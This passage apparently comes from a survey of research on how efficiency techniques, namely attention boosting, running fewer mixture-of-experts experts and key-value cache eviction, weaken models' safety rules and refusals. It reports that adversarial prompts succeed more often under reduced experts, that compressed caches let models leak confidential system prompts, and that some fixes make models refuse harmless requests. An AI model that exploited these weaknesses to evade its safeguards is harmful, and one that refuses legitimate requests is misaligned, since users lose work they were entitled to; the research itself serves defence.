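Any share of attention that a head reserves for instructions has to come from the rest of the text. A target of 10% takes little, lowering the other tokens' total in the example above from 98% to 90.7%. Higher targets take much more, and Venkateswaran and Contractor describe a case where an extreme target made the output incoherent. Raising the target also made two models refuse more harmful requests but answer noticeably fewer harmless ones. Extra attention to a safety instruction can therefore make a model more inclined to refuse without making it better at recognising harm.

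Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, found a similar trade-off when they rebuilt SpotLight from its description. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems and told it to answer in a fixed format. With a target of 30%, the model used the right format in 98.8% of answers, up from 79.2%, but the proportion of problems it solved fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. With a target of 10%, it used the right format in 95.4% of answers and solved 78.7% of the problems.

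Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, observed the loss in ordinary conversation. They told a model to sound sad and asked it to define art. With a SpotLight target of 20%, the model gave a mournful definition, but at 40% it described its sadness and ignored the question.

They also proved that reserving too much attention for the operator's instructions can suppress legitimate user instructions. Their proof uses an idealised model in which attention combines simple if-then rules from the operator and the user. A fact becomes active only if its total support reaches about two thirds. In the simplest case, a fact depends on one user rule, and its support equals the share of attention that the operator's instructions don't hold. If they hold more than about a third, the fact stays inactive and the user's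 rule has no effect. As more rules compete for the remaining share, each gets less of it, so a smaller reserve is enough to suppress one of them.

The theorem assumes that the instructions reach their full target share of attention, but SpotLight's formula gives them less. In the simple case, a passage that starts with almost no attention would need a target of about 50% to end up with a third of it. Real transformers are also far more complicated than a set of if-then rules. The proof makes the failure plausible and shows why it should get worse as the target rises, but we can't use it to find a safe target for a real model.

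Guardieiro and colleagues propose a method called InstABoost, which multiplies the instructions' terms by the same factor everywhere, whatever share they already have. In their tests it kept answers relevant even at high strengths. However, it has no floor, as a comparison with a factor of 5 makes clear:

| Original share | With a fixed factor of 5 | With a SpotLight target of 10% |
|---|---|---|
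| 15% | 46.9% | 15.0% |
| 2% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 9.1% |

A fixed factor helps most where the instructions already get a reasonable share of attention, and it can't stop that share from shrinking as the context grows. Neither InstABoost nor SpotLight guarantees better behaviour. When Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to complete sentences in a non-toxic way, it succeeded 64% of the time with the plain instruction, 62% with InstABoost and 58% with SpotLight. These differences are within the margin of error for 100 test cases, but there is no sign that extra attention helped.

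Kang and Kim's method, DIRECTER, strengthens the instructions in the cache at each step and compares the model's most likely next token with and without this change. It accepts the modified model's token only if the unmodified model gives that token at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise it applies the change to fewer layers and tries again, and if no token passes, it makes no change at that step. With this check, Llama 3.1 8B used the right format in 99.1% of answers and solved 86.9% of the mathematics problems, more than it solved without any intervention.

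This check has a serious drawback for safety rules. If a long context has already made the unmodified model very unlikely to refuse, the first token of a refusal may fail the check, and DIRECTER will discard it. The method avoids overemphasis by using the unmodified model's probabilities to reject corrections, so it can't guarantee that a rule has any influence in exactly the cases where the unmodified model is wrong.

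Enforcing a floor also takes extra time and memory. SpotLight increased Llama 3.1 8B's average response time on IFEval from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds. It needs access to the attention weights during generation, which rules out some caching optimisations and increases memory use.

### Sparse attention and training

The proof of dispersion depends on softmax giving every token a positive weight, but sparse attention gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a head keeps only the 64 tokens with the highest scores and applies softmax to those. A token with a score 8 higher than the others then gets 98% of the weight, whether the context holds 1,000 tokens or 100,000.

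Under that condition, the head does not read a rule at all if 64 other tokens outscore it, whereas before the rule would lose its share of attention gradually. A designer could exempt the rule's tokens from the selection, much as a server can protect them from cache eviction. The head would then always read them, though possibly with little weight. Some models also have layers that read only the most recent tokens, and those layers cannot directly read an early rule, however high it would score.

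At the extreme, a temperature of zero gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token. Veličković and colleagues note that large transformers trained this way tend to work poorly. Switching an already trained model to zero temperature can also reduce its accuracy, because the wrong item may score highest in a larger set. Sparse attention does not have to disperse, but it helps a rule only if the model has learned to score that rule highly.

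Training can encourage this without fixing a share in advance. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, trained models to be as useful to the user as possible while following the system prompt to at least a set standard. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and another language model judges them twice, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness. Training rewards a combination of the two scores:

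usefulness + λ × compliance

Both scores are relative to the other responses to the same prompt. The weight λ rises when average compliance is below the standard. For example, if the standard is 0.8, average compliance is 0.6 and the step size is 0.5, λ rises by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. When average compliance is above the standard, λ falls and training concentrates on usefulness again. Adjusting λ this way avoids a fixed trade-off in which a very useful response could make up for a broken rule.

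Chen and colleagues trained models on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts and tested them on 200. In half of the pairs, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. They report that HIPO improved both compliance and usefulness in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and that the trained models gave more attention to the system prompt. This shift came from training on behaviour, without a target for attention, and it may have caused the better compliance or only accompanied it.

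SpotLight guarantees a share of attention, but that share may not produce the intended behaviour. HIPO trains for the behaviour without guaranteeing any share of attention. Its standard applies to average compliance during training, so a model can meet it and still break a rule in a particular conversation, especially one much longer than those it was trained on.

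## Safety when a model runs fewer experts

An operator can reduce the amount of computation in a mixture-of-experts model by changing one number in a configuration file, whereas changing how a model distributes its attention leaves the amount about the same.

### How many experts a token gets

For each token, the router scores every expert in a layer, and the layer runs the k experts with the highest scores. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router chooses. The layer's output for a token x is

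output = S(x) + w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x) + … + wₖEₖ(x)

Here E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, the weights w₁ to wₖ come from their scores, and S is the output of the shared experts, if the model has any.

Lowering k saves time mainly because the graphics processor has less to read from memory. A server generates text for a batch of requests together, one token per request at each step. Before an expert can process any of these tokens, the processor has to fetch the expert's parameters, and in a small batch this takes longer than the arithmetic. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, model the time for one layer as

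time = b × T + a × B × k

B is the number of requests in the batch, and T is the number of different experts the batch uses. Fetching an expert takes time b, and processing one token with it takes time a. In Qwen3-30B, each token uses k = 8 of 128 experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of 16 requests uses about 82 experts, and cutting k to 6 would reduce this to about 69. In a batch of 128 requests, the cut saves almost nothing because nearly every expert is in use at either setting.

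Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* that keeping about two thirds of the chosen experts preserved 98.8% of performance on average across nine models. The models they timed ran 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Their eleven benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code and general reasoning, but none tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Lowering k, the number of experts that process each token, is the most direct way for an operator to cut computation inside a network. When k falls from 4 to 3, one expert that would have processed the token does not run.

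### Refusal weakens while accuracy holds

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how running fewer experts affects refusals. They gave nine models 472 harmful requests from two public collections, both in plain wording and with published adversarial prompts. Each model answered every request twice, once with its usual experts and once with about two thirds of them. The models always picked the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness, but some remains because rounding differs slightly from batch to batch. When the researchers reran the unmodified models with the requests in a different order, harmful compliance changed by at most 2.75 percentage points.

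These are the results for seven of the models with an adversarial prompt that discourages refusal:

| Model | Experts kept | Harmful compliance before | After | Change in points | Rescales weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | 65.0% | +18.4 | No |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | 33.7% | +9.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | 50.2% | +6.6 | No |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | 42.5% | +0.8 | Yes |
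| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | 6.0% | −0.6 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | 5.8% | −4.2 | Yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | 81.6% | −5.3 | Yes |

Only the first three models became significantly less safe, and Qwen3-30B and Moonlight became safer. The other two models, which the researchers added later, became significantly less safe only when they lost more experts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have noticed little. A compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its harmful compliance fell by 8.5 points, so a general loss of quality does not explain the drop in safety.

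The effect also depended on the wording of the request. Qwen1.5-MoE answered 7.6% of the plainly worded harmful requests with either number of experts. Ling-lite's harmful compliance hardly changed in the table but rose by 6.8 points with a different adversarial prompt.

The figures in the table come from an automated judge, Llama Guard 3. With a second automated judge, the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE was 16.5 points. Two people also labelled 587 responses from two of the models without knowing which setting had produced them. They found that clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, or 17.0 points if partial answers are included. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, clearly harmful answers rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance, or 4.7 points with partial answers included. The largest effect is therefore well supported, but the smallest depends on whether partial answers are counted.

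The last column of the table suggests that one cause is a drop in the experts' total weight. Suppose the four chosen experts have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.75. Without the fourth expert, the total is 0.65, so the remaining three contribute less to the layer's output than the four did. Models that rescale the weights to keep the total constant were mostly unaffected.

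Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the effects of removing experts and lowering their total weight separately. Harmful compliance rose in all three affected models when they kept all the experts but lowered their weights by the same proportion. When they removed experts but restored the total weight, it rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE. So the problem in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite seems to have been a weaker signal from the experts rather than too little computation, and rescaling the weights might be enough to fix it.

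This makes it harder to call the failure starvation. The operator reduced computation, and in the paired comparison this made some models less safe. But the cut applied to every kind of processing, and the experiment did not identify experts that serve refusal and lost their slots to others. Qwen1.5-MoE fits the idea of starvation best, because it became less safe even with the total weight restored, while its general accuracy hardly changed.

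### A reserve for the opening

Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE responses that turned from safe to harmful, 92 differed from the original response at the first token. The researchers then used fewer experts only for the prompt and the first token and let the original model write the rest. This reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful responses in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. Such an early effect is plausible because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response.

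Running fewer experts also shifted the activations at the last token of the prompt along the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, as if the request were less harmful. Undoing the shift removed 97% of the first-token effect in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while changes along random directions did not reduce it.

SafeStart, the remedy that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight generated tokens, then fewer for the rest. Suppose an operator cuts k from 4 to 3 and the response has 256 tokens. In each layer, the chosen experts then run this many times:

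| Setting | Calculation | Expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 256 × 4 | 1,024 |
| Fewer experts throughout | 256 × 3 | 768 |
| SafeStart | 8 × 4 + 248 × 3 | 776 |

The reserve adds eight runs per layer, about 1%. The prompt adds more, since 500 tokens need 2,000 runs instead of 1,500. However, the processor can fetch an expert once and use it for many prompt tokens, so these runs take little extra time. With SafeStart, the first token arrived within 1% of the original model's time. Using fewer experts throughout made it arrive 3 to 6% sooner.

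With SafeStart, harmful compliance was 0.6 points lower than in the original model for Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.6 points higher for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.3 points higher for OLMoE. When the server generated a fixed batch of 8 or 32 responses, SafeStart kept at least 85% of the speed gained by using fewer experts. It kept less when requests arrived at random times, as in a real service. For Qwen1.5-MoE at one to four requests per second, it kept 60 to 65% of the gain, or 72 to 83% when all responses had the same length.

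The reserve also lets an operator run even fewer experts on later tokens. With about half of the experts running after the opening, the three models generated text 38 to 44% faster than the originals in batches of eight, and harmful compliance rose by at most 0.6 points. The reserve has little value in large batches, where running fewer experts saves so little time that an operator can run them all.

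The researchers tested SafeStart again on 889 new requests, choosing their analysis before generating any responses. Using fewer experts throughout raised harmful compliance by 21.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 in OLMoE. With SafeStart, the rises were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the researchers could not rule out a rise above the 3-point margin they had set in advance.

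On these requests, protecting only the prompt and the first token removed 81% of the combined rise, compared with 90% for eight tokens. Protecting 32 tokens kept only 77 to 82% of the speed gain.

### When harm appears later

A fixed reserve of computation at the start helps only if the model decides early whether to comply. With two adversarial prompts that can delay this decision, SafeStart did worse than a uniform cut, which uses fewer experts throughout. In Ling-lite, harmful compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 with the uniform cut. In Qwen1.5-MoE, it rose by 5.1 points with SafeStart and fell by 0.2 with the uniform cut. Across all 40 combinations of models, prompts and settings tested, SafeStart was never significantly worse than both the original model and the uniform cut. But in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, one of the models added later, the first token did not account for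 the rise in harmful compliance.

Reasoning models raise a similar difficulty. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B gradually settles on refusing or complying as it reasons, and eight tokens would cover only the first few words of that reasoning. The model did not become less safe when it ran three of its four experts, so it may not need protection at that setting, but another reasoning model might.

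An agent can also encounter the harmful part of a task long after its first response, for example in a document it opens. SafeStart's software handles only a single exchange, but a later version could treat every new document or user message as a fresh prompt and run all the experts for it. If the harm first appears in the model's own text, there is no new input to signal when to run them all.

In real-time scheduling, a reserved budget renews every period. By analogy, a server could run all the experts for eight of every 64 tokens. In the example above, this would take 800 expert runs per layer instead of 1,024. It might not restore a refusal, because the full set of experts would be continuing text that the reduced set had written.

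### Experts that always run

A designer could instead put safety processing in the shared experts, which run for every token no matter how low an operator sets k. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to these experts on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses. The additions amounted to 0.06 to 0.25% of each model's parameters, and the router and all other experts stayed the same.

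Compliance with direct harmful requests fell in all four models after the training, from 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE-16B and from 27.5% to 15.6% in Qwen1.5-MoE. Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one point. Adversarial prompts remained a problem, and Qwen1.5-MoE still answered 57.5% of them, compared with 66.4% before.

Shared experts are guaranteed to run, but their computation is not reserved for safety. They also process ordinary language, and only training can make them contribute to refusal. In the SafeStart results, Qwen1.5-MoE had a larger rise in harmful compliance than any other model in the table when it lost one expert in four, even though it has a shared expert as wide as four of its other experts. Training the shared expert might have prevented this, but Meng and colleagues did not test their models with a smaller k.

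In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for routed experts that run more often when an adversarial prompt succeeds than when the model refuses the same request in plain wording. They first trained only these experts to refuse, keeping the router fixed. They then trained the router to send the adversarial and plain versions of a request along similar paths. Selecting 10 to 15% of the experts in each layer gave the best balance between safety and usefulness.

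In one test of OLMoE, the selected experts accounted for most of the safety improvement from training, but not all of it. The trained model gave a harmless response to every adversarial request. Returning the selected experts to their original parameters lowered the rate of harmless responses to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Putting the trained experts into the original model raised its rate from 10% to 74%.

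Liang and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training, which changes the whole model, works partly by sending harmful requests to different experts. When they forced the model to use its original routes for the prompt, the rate of harmless responses fell from nearly 100% to between 54 and 61%, depending on the adversarial prompt. With their own method, the rate stayed at 94% or above. A server that changes a token's experts to save time could also weaken safety that depends on routing, although this experiment did not test that.

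The drawback is that models refuse more harmless requests. After training against several adversarial prompts, Qwen3-30B refused 24% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 5%. Training the whole model led to refusal rates of 50 to 97%.

An operator could not simply make all the selected experts run for every token. In OLMoE, 10 to 15% of a layer's 64 experts is six to ten experts, but the layer has only eight slots per token. In Qwen3-30B, the same share is 13 to 19 experts, also for eight slots. Reserving slots for the whole set would leave little or no room for other experts, or would require a much larger k.

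### One protected component or many

Concentrating safety in a shared expert makes it easy to guarantee that the relevant computation runs, but leaves the model vulnerable if that expert is too small or fails to detect a particular kind of harm. Spreading safety over many experts avoids this single point of failure, but each token is then routed to only some of them, and to even fewer when k is lowered.

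Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, conclude from three existing models that refusal is distributed unevenly and does not depend on a single mechanism. A designer who wants to concentrate refusal therefore has to train the model to work differently.

Meng and colleagues compared both approaches in Qwen1.5-MoE, using a variant of SEAL that tries to preserve the safety-related neurons already in the shared expert:

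| Experts trained | Harmful compliance, direct requests | Harmful compliance, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| Three routed experts | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| Ten routed experts | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared expert | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| Shared expert and three routed experts | 8.2% | 61.8% |

The shared expert's advantage probably comes partly from running for every token, and Meng and colleagues also report that routed experts receive a weaker training signal. The advantage does not come from size, because the shared expert has about as many trained parameters as three routed experts. Training both kinds of expert worked best for direct requests, but not for adversarial ones.

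Qwen3.5 shows the danger of relying on the shared expert alone for safety. Its shared expert is only about a tenth as wide as that of Qwen1.5-MoE, and most of its safety processing seems to take place in the routed experts. Training with SEAL reduced harmful compliance on direct requests from 5.8% to 1.1%. But when Meng and colleagues disabled safety-related neurons in the routed experts, the SEAL-trained model answered 13.2% of harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for the model without SEAL training. They suggest that the training had changed how the rest of the model worked. A small component that always runs is therefore better as an addition to distributed safety processing than as a replacement.

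### When requests share a batch

Reducing k, the number of experts that process each token, gives every token less computation. In some designs, one user's request can also reduce the computation another's receives. Older mixture-of-experts systems often limited how many tokens an expert could process at once. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines this limit as the average load multiplied by a chosen factor. If 64 tokens each go to one of eight experts, the average load is eight tokens, and a factor of 1.25 sets the limit at ten. If 14 tokens are routed to the same expert, it does not process four of them.

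*OpenMoE* (2024) describes a rule under which an expert that is full does not process the tokens that arrive last. This is starvation in the strict sense, because other tokens have taken the capacity those tokens needed. A request's output can therefore depend on other people's requests, which *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) notes cannot happen in a model without experts. If the full expert contributes to refusal, an unrelated request could weaken the refusal.

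Dropping tokens also harms ordinary performance. *MegaBlocks* (2022) reports a significant loss of quality in its own tests and cites models that needed a capacity factor of 11 to avoid dropping any tokens. Current serving systems generally do not drop tokens. In the systems that *RaMP* (2026) describes, the experts' loads add up to the number of tokens multiplied by k, so every token gets all its chosen experts. Requests still compete for time, since the busiest processor in one example received up to twice the average load.

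Requests in the same batch can also affect one another through rounding. When the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE was run twice with the requests in a different order, nine of the 472 responses changed from safe to harmful and eleven changed from harmful to safe. The software behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) removes this source of variation by making a token's output identical to the last bit wherever the token is in a batch.

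However, some newer methods for reducing memory traffic make a token's experts depend on the batch again. In the method of Oncescu and colleagues, each token keeps a few of its highest-scoring experts and can add others only if they are already in use for another request. Suppose a token would normally use experts A, B, C and D, and the guaranteed minimum is two. It always gets A and B, but it gets C only if C is among the guaranteed experts of another token in the batch. If the model needs C to refuse a request, other users' requests can then affect whether it refuses.

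This minimum is a reserve because no other request can take it away. With a minimum of three experts, Qwen3-30B scored 80.0% on a mathematics test, close to its usual 80.4%, but it scored only 51.2% when it ran three experts with no additions. Oncescu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, science and code, so their results do not show whether the minimum is enough for the model to refuse harmful requests.

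*XShare* (2026) instead chooses experts for the batch as a whole, favouring those that score highly across many requests. An expert that is very important for one harmful request but not for the others could be left out. *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (2026) adds a preference for experts that the batch used in the previous step, so a token's computation can also depend on which experts other requests used in that step. An operator who adopts such a method would have to test refusals in mixed batches, because requests don't compete for experts when they are tested one at a time.

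## Safety instructions and the limited key-value cache

A model can run all its experts on every token and still break a rule because the server has deleted the rule from the key-value cache. The cache grows by the same amount with every new token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. For Qwen3-8B, the result is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 144 KiB. Chatterjee (2026) calculates in *PACE* that a session of 100,000 tokens needs 14.7 GB and a session of a million needs 147 GB. A 24 GB graphics card also has to hold the model, so it runs out of memory long before a million tokens.

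Some servers delete the entries of an earlier conversation and recompute them if it resumes, as *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes. Recomputing takes time, but the model loses no information. Deleting entries during a conversation is riskier because the model continues without them.

### How a policy chooses what to keep

An eviction policy ranks the entries and keeps as many as the memory budget allows. Chen, Geh and colleagues, whose study found that eviction treats instructions unevenly, compared five policies on prompts with two instructions:

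| Policy | Signal | Entries it keeps | Instruction it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Position | The first four and the most recent | The later one |
| H2O | Past attention | Those that later tokens attended to most, on average | The later one |
| TOVA | Past attention | Those that the last token attends to most | The more forcefully worded one |
| K-Norm | Key size | Those with small keys, which tend to attract more attention | The earlier one |
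| SnapKV | Position and attention | The last few, and those that they attend to most | The later one |

None of these signals measures how serious losing an entry would be. Suppose a customer-service model has a rule against giving out other customers' addresses. For fifty turns, users ask about deliveries and refunds, so the rule receives little attention and a policy based on past attention ranks it below the latest refund record. When someone asks for another customer's address, the model might have attended strongly to the rule, but the server has already deleted it. Rate-monotonic scheduling similarly ignores criticality.

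Newer eviction policies can learn which tokens to keep. *Cache What Lasts* (2025) gives each token a learned retention score and evicts the token with the lowest score. This would protect a rarely used rule only if training included cases where losing such a rule mattered.

### A directive that survived and a rule that did not

Chen, Geh and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 system prompts. Each prompt contained a task directive, such as a required format, and a rule to keep the model's instructions confidential. They compressed the system prompt before any request arrived. They made an ordinary request to see whether the model followed the directive, and asked for the instructions to see whether it followed the rule. They measured leakage by how much of the directive's text appeared in the response.

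When the rule came first and the directive second, most policies preserved the directive well even under heavy compression, but leakage rose quickly. Leakage fell again at the highest compression because the model had lost the text it would have leaked, so a low leakage score there doesn't mean that the model is following the rule again.

Much of the difference is explained by the share of cache entries kept for each instruction. Policies that preserved the directive kept most of its entries and deleted more of the rule's. This imbalance was greatest under StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which also leaked the most. When the researchers put the directive first, performance on the directive fell quickly instead, although the results did not simply reverse.

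Keeping an equal share of each instruction is not enough if a policy keeps the wrong tokens. K-Norm came closest to treating the two instructions equally, yet it leaked a lot and followed directives poorly. Some instructions also degrade more easily than others, even when a prompt contains only one.

### Two ways to protect the rule

Chen, Geh and colleagues propose two changes that work with any of the five policies. Whitelisting has three steps:

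1. Mark the entries that must stay.
2. Subtract their number from the budget.
3. Let the ordinary policy fill the remaining places from the other entries.

Fair eviction divides the budget instead:

1. Split the prompt into its instructions.
2. Give each instruction a part of the budget in proportion to its length.
3. Apply the ordinary policy within each instruction. If the policy uses attention, count only attention from tokens in the same instruction.

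Suppose an 80-token rule comes before a 320-token directive, and the cache has room for 200 of the 400 entries. StreamingLLM keeps the first four entries and the last 196, so almost the whole rule disappears:

| Method | Rule entries kept | Directive entries kept |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM alone | 4 of 80 (5%) | 196 of 320 (61%) |
| Whitelisting a 20-token phrase in the rule | 24 of 80 (30%) | 176 of 320 (55%) |
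| Whitelisting the whole rule | 80 of 80 (100%) | 120 of 320 (38%) |
| Fair eviction | 40 of 80 (50%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

In the experiments, the researchers whitelisted only the phrase that forbids disclosure and gives the reply to use instead. They scored each remedy by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the mean scores for compression between 40% and 70%:

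| Policy | Whitelisting, Llama 3 | Whitelisting, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

A score of 0.2 could mean that leakage fell by 0.4 while directive accuracy stayed the same. StreamingLLM gained most because it had been deleting whichever instruction came first. The gains for H2O and K-Norm on Llama 3 were small, and two of them, 0.006 and 0.001, were smaller than their margins of variation. When the average also included lighter compression, starting at 10%, fair eviction made K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen2.5.

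This is better evidence of starvation than the experiments on attention or experts provide. The total budget stayed the same, the rule lost cache entries to another instruction, and giving some of them back reduced leakage. The result covers only one kind of rule and the compression of a fixed prompt. In a live conversation, the software would also have to recognise new instructions as they arrived.

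### When the protected entries do not fit

Chen, Geh and colleagues report no whitelisting results beyond 70% compression, because the protected entries would no longer have fitted in the cache. If the cache in the example had room for only 60 entries, no policy could keep all 80 entries of the rule. Fair eviction works with a cache of any size because it sets no minimum number of the rule's entries to keep, but in this case it would keep only 12.

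Whitelisting needs the same kind of admission control as processor scheduling, although the researchers do not make this comparison. A server could stop pinning text once the pinned entries fill a set fraction of the cache. The policy in *Learning how to Forget* (2026) has a simple version of this check. It protects the control text at the start of a prompt only up to a maximum length, which is smaller than the cache.

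The check has to reserve cache space for more than the safety rule. Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, tested seven eviction policies on question answering and found that all of them failed almost completely unless they protected both ends of the prompt. With room for 256 entries, about 13% of a typical prompt, Qwen2.5-3B reached 3.6% of its normal score under a policy that evicts the least recently used entries. Reserving 26 places at each end raised this to 89.4%. Without the reserve, the model mostly repeated fragments of text, probably because it had lost the markers that separate the instructions, the question and the answer. A server that pinned a safety rule but deleted these markers might therefore get an unusable response. Reserving 26 places at the start might also fail to protect the rule, which could come later in a long system prompt.

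If protected text exceeds the budget, the software must choose which passages to give up first. Chatterjee's system takes a plan that lists which later steps will need each passage, and it keeps the passages needed soonest. Like earliest-deadline-first scheduling, this ranks by urgency and ignores criticality. A passage loses its protection after the last step listed for it, so a rule that always applies would have to be listed for every step.

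Pinning a passage does not ensure that the model can use it. In coding sessions of 100,000 tokens, Chatterjee kept 99.6% of the definitions that later steps needed, but accuracy fell from 93% to 64% as the distance between a definition and its use grew from 2,000 to 90,000 tokens. Renumbering the surviving tokens so that they appeared closer together kept accuracy between 97% and 100%. The experiment tested code definitions, not safety rules, but a pinned rule at the start of a long session could have the same problem. Eviction can also help the model use a rule that stays in the cache, because the deleted text no longer competes for attention. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) reports that selective eviction was sometimes more accurate than keeping the full cache.

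### Equal shares and unequal stakes

Fair eviction treats every token as equally important, so a long formatting guide gets more places than a short prohibition. Chen, Geh and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes instructions of similar importance. They also offer an adjustable version:

places = λ × fair places + (1 − λ) × ordinary places

In the example, the rule gets 4 places under ordinary StreamingLLM and 40 under fair eviction, so a λ of 0.5 gives it 22. In tests of StreamingLLM with the instructions in both orders, λ values of 0.8 and 1 were among the best compromises between leakage and task performance at 75% of the compression levels, compared with 45% for the ordinary policy. However, λ cannot exceed 1, so the rule never gets more than its fair share if the ordinary policy gives it less.

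A budget based on criticality could multiply each instruction's length by a weight before dividing the places. If the rule had a weight of 2 and the directive a weight of 1, the rule would get 200 × 160 / (160 + 320), or about 67 places, and the directive 133. If the rule's weight were 3, the formula would give it about 86 places, more than its 80 entries, so it would keep all of them and the directive would get the remaining 120 places.

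Weights suit text that loses value gradually, such as a set of examples. A prohibition may become useless if the server deletes the one phrase specifying what is forbidden. A partly deleted rule can still work, because the remaining entries also carry information about the words before them. But nobody can tell from the percentage alone whether it will, so pinning is safer for short, critical rules.

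Matam and Kim (2026), in *MemDecay*, combine pinning with priorities. The software around an agent labels each passage by its role, such as system prompt, plan, tool output or working notes. The system prompt stays in the cache permanently. Every other token gets a score:

score = b × e^(−λt) + α × recent attention

Here b is the starting priority for that role, λ is the rate at which the priority fades, α is the weight on attention, and t is the time since the token entered the cache or last received substantial attention. In tests with two small Qwen models, the system prompt's influence on attention took 148 to 189 generated tokens to halve, while the influence of working notes took 14 to 16. Without pinning, even the system prompt would gradually lose priority.

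MemDecay preserved pinned facts as well as the full cache did, while no competing policy preserved more than 13 of 24. For unpinned text, a policy based on accumulated attention did better than MemDecay, so MemDecay's priorities worked less well than its guarantee for pinned text. The priorities also depend on correct labels, so a safety rule in a retrieved document would get that document's low priority.

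### Refusals under compression

The confidentiality rule existed only in the prompt, so evicting it from the cache left the model with no copy. Safety training builds other refusals into a model's parameters, which cache eviction does not change.

In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested these refusals in Qwen2.5-3B. Each prompt contained safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of neutral text, then one of 200 harmful requests. They evicted all but the first four cache entries and the last 30%, which removed nearly all the safety instructions but kept the request. Refusals appeared to fall from 98.0% to 80.5% when counted by searching for standard refusal phrases, but a trained classifier measured 99.0% before eviction and 99.5% after. A human reviewer agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed. In most of these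 cases, the model still refused but used different words.

On a second set of requests, however, the classifier's measurement fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, which suggests a small real loss. SnapKV caused no drop on the first set by either measure.

This makes the results in Ni and Lao's *AnchorKV* (2026) harder to interpret, because they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as compliant. With a compression method that passes only a quarter of the prompt's tokens to the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, measured harmful compliance on adversarial prompts rose from 44.0% to 50.6% in one test and from 29.9% to 63.2% in another. Some of that rise may reflect refusals worded differently.

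Ni and Lao's defence changes which tokens the method keeps. Much as Arditi and colleagues did, they found a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. AnchorKV then subtracts a penalty from the score of each token that lies far towards the harmful side:

score = attention score − λ × average attention score × harm score

The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest attention scores are exempt. With λ = 10, measured harmful compliance fell from 68% to 13%, and the average score on 16 ordinary tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6. At λ = 300, the penalty was too strong, and harmful compliance reached 78%, higher than with no penalty.

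AnchorKV's penalty makes the server more likely to delete tokens associated with harm, but it does not reserve memory for safety processing. The model may therefore fail to comply because it no longer has enough of the request to answer it. This fits poorly with one of Ni and Lao's explanations for the original problem, that compression deletes the harmful words a model needs in order to refuse.

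*When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) found that compression can raise or lower harmful compliance, depending on the model, the compression method and the kind of adversarial prompt. An operator therefore has to test the exact combination in use, with a better measure than the presence of refusal phrases.

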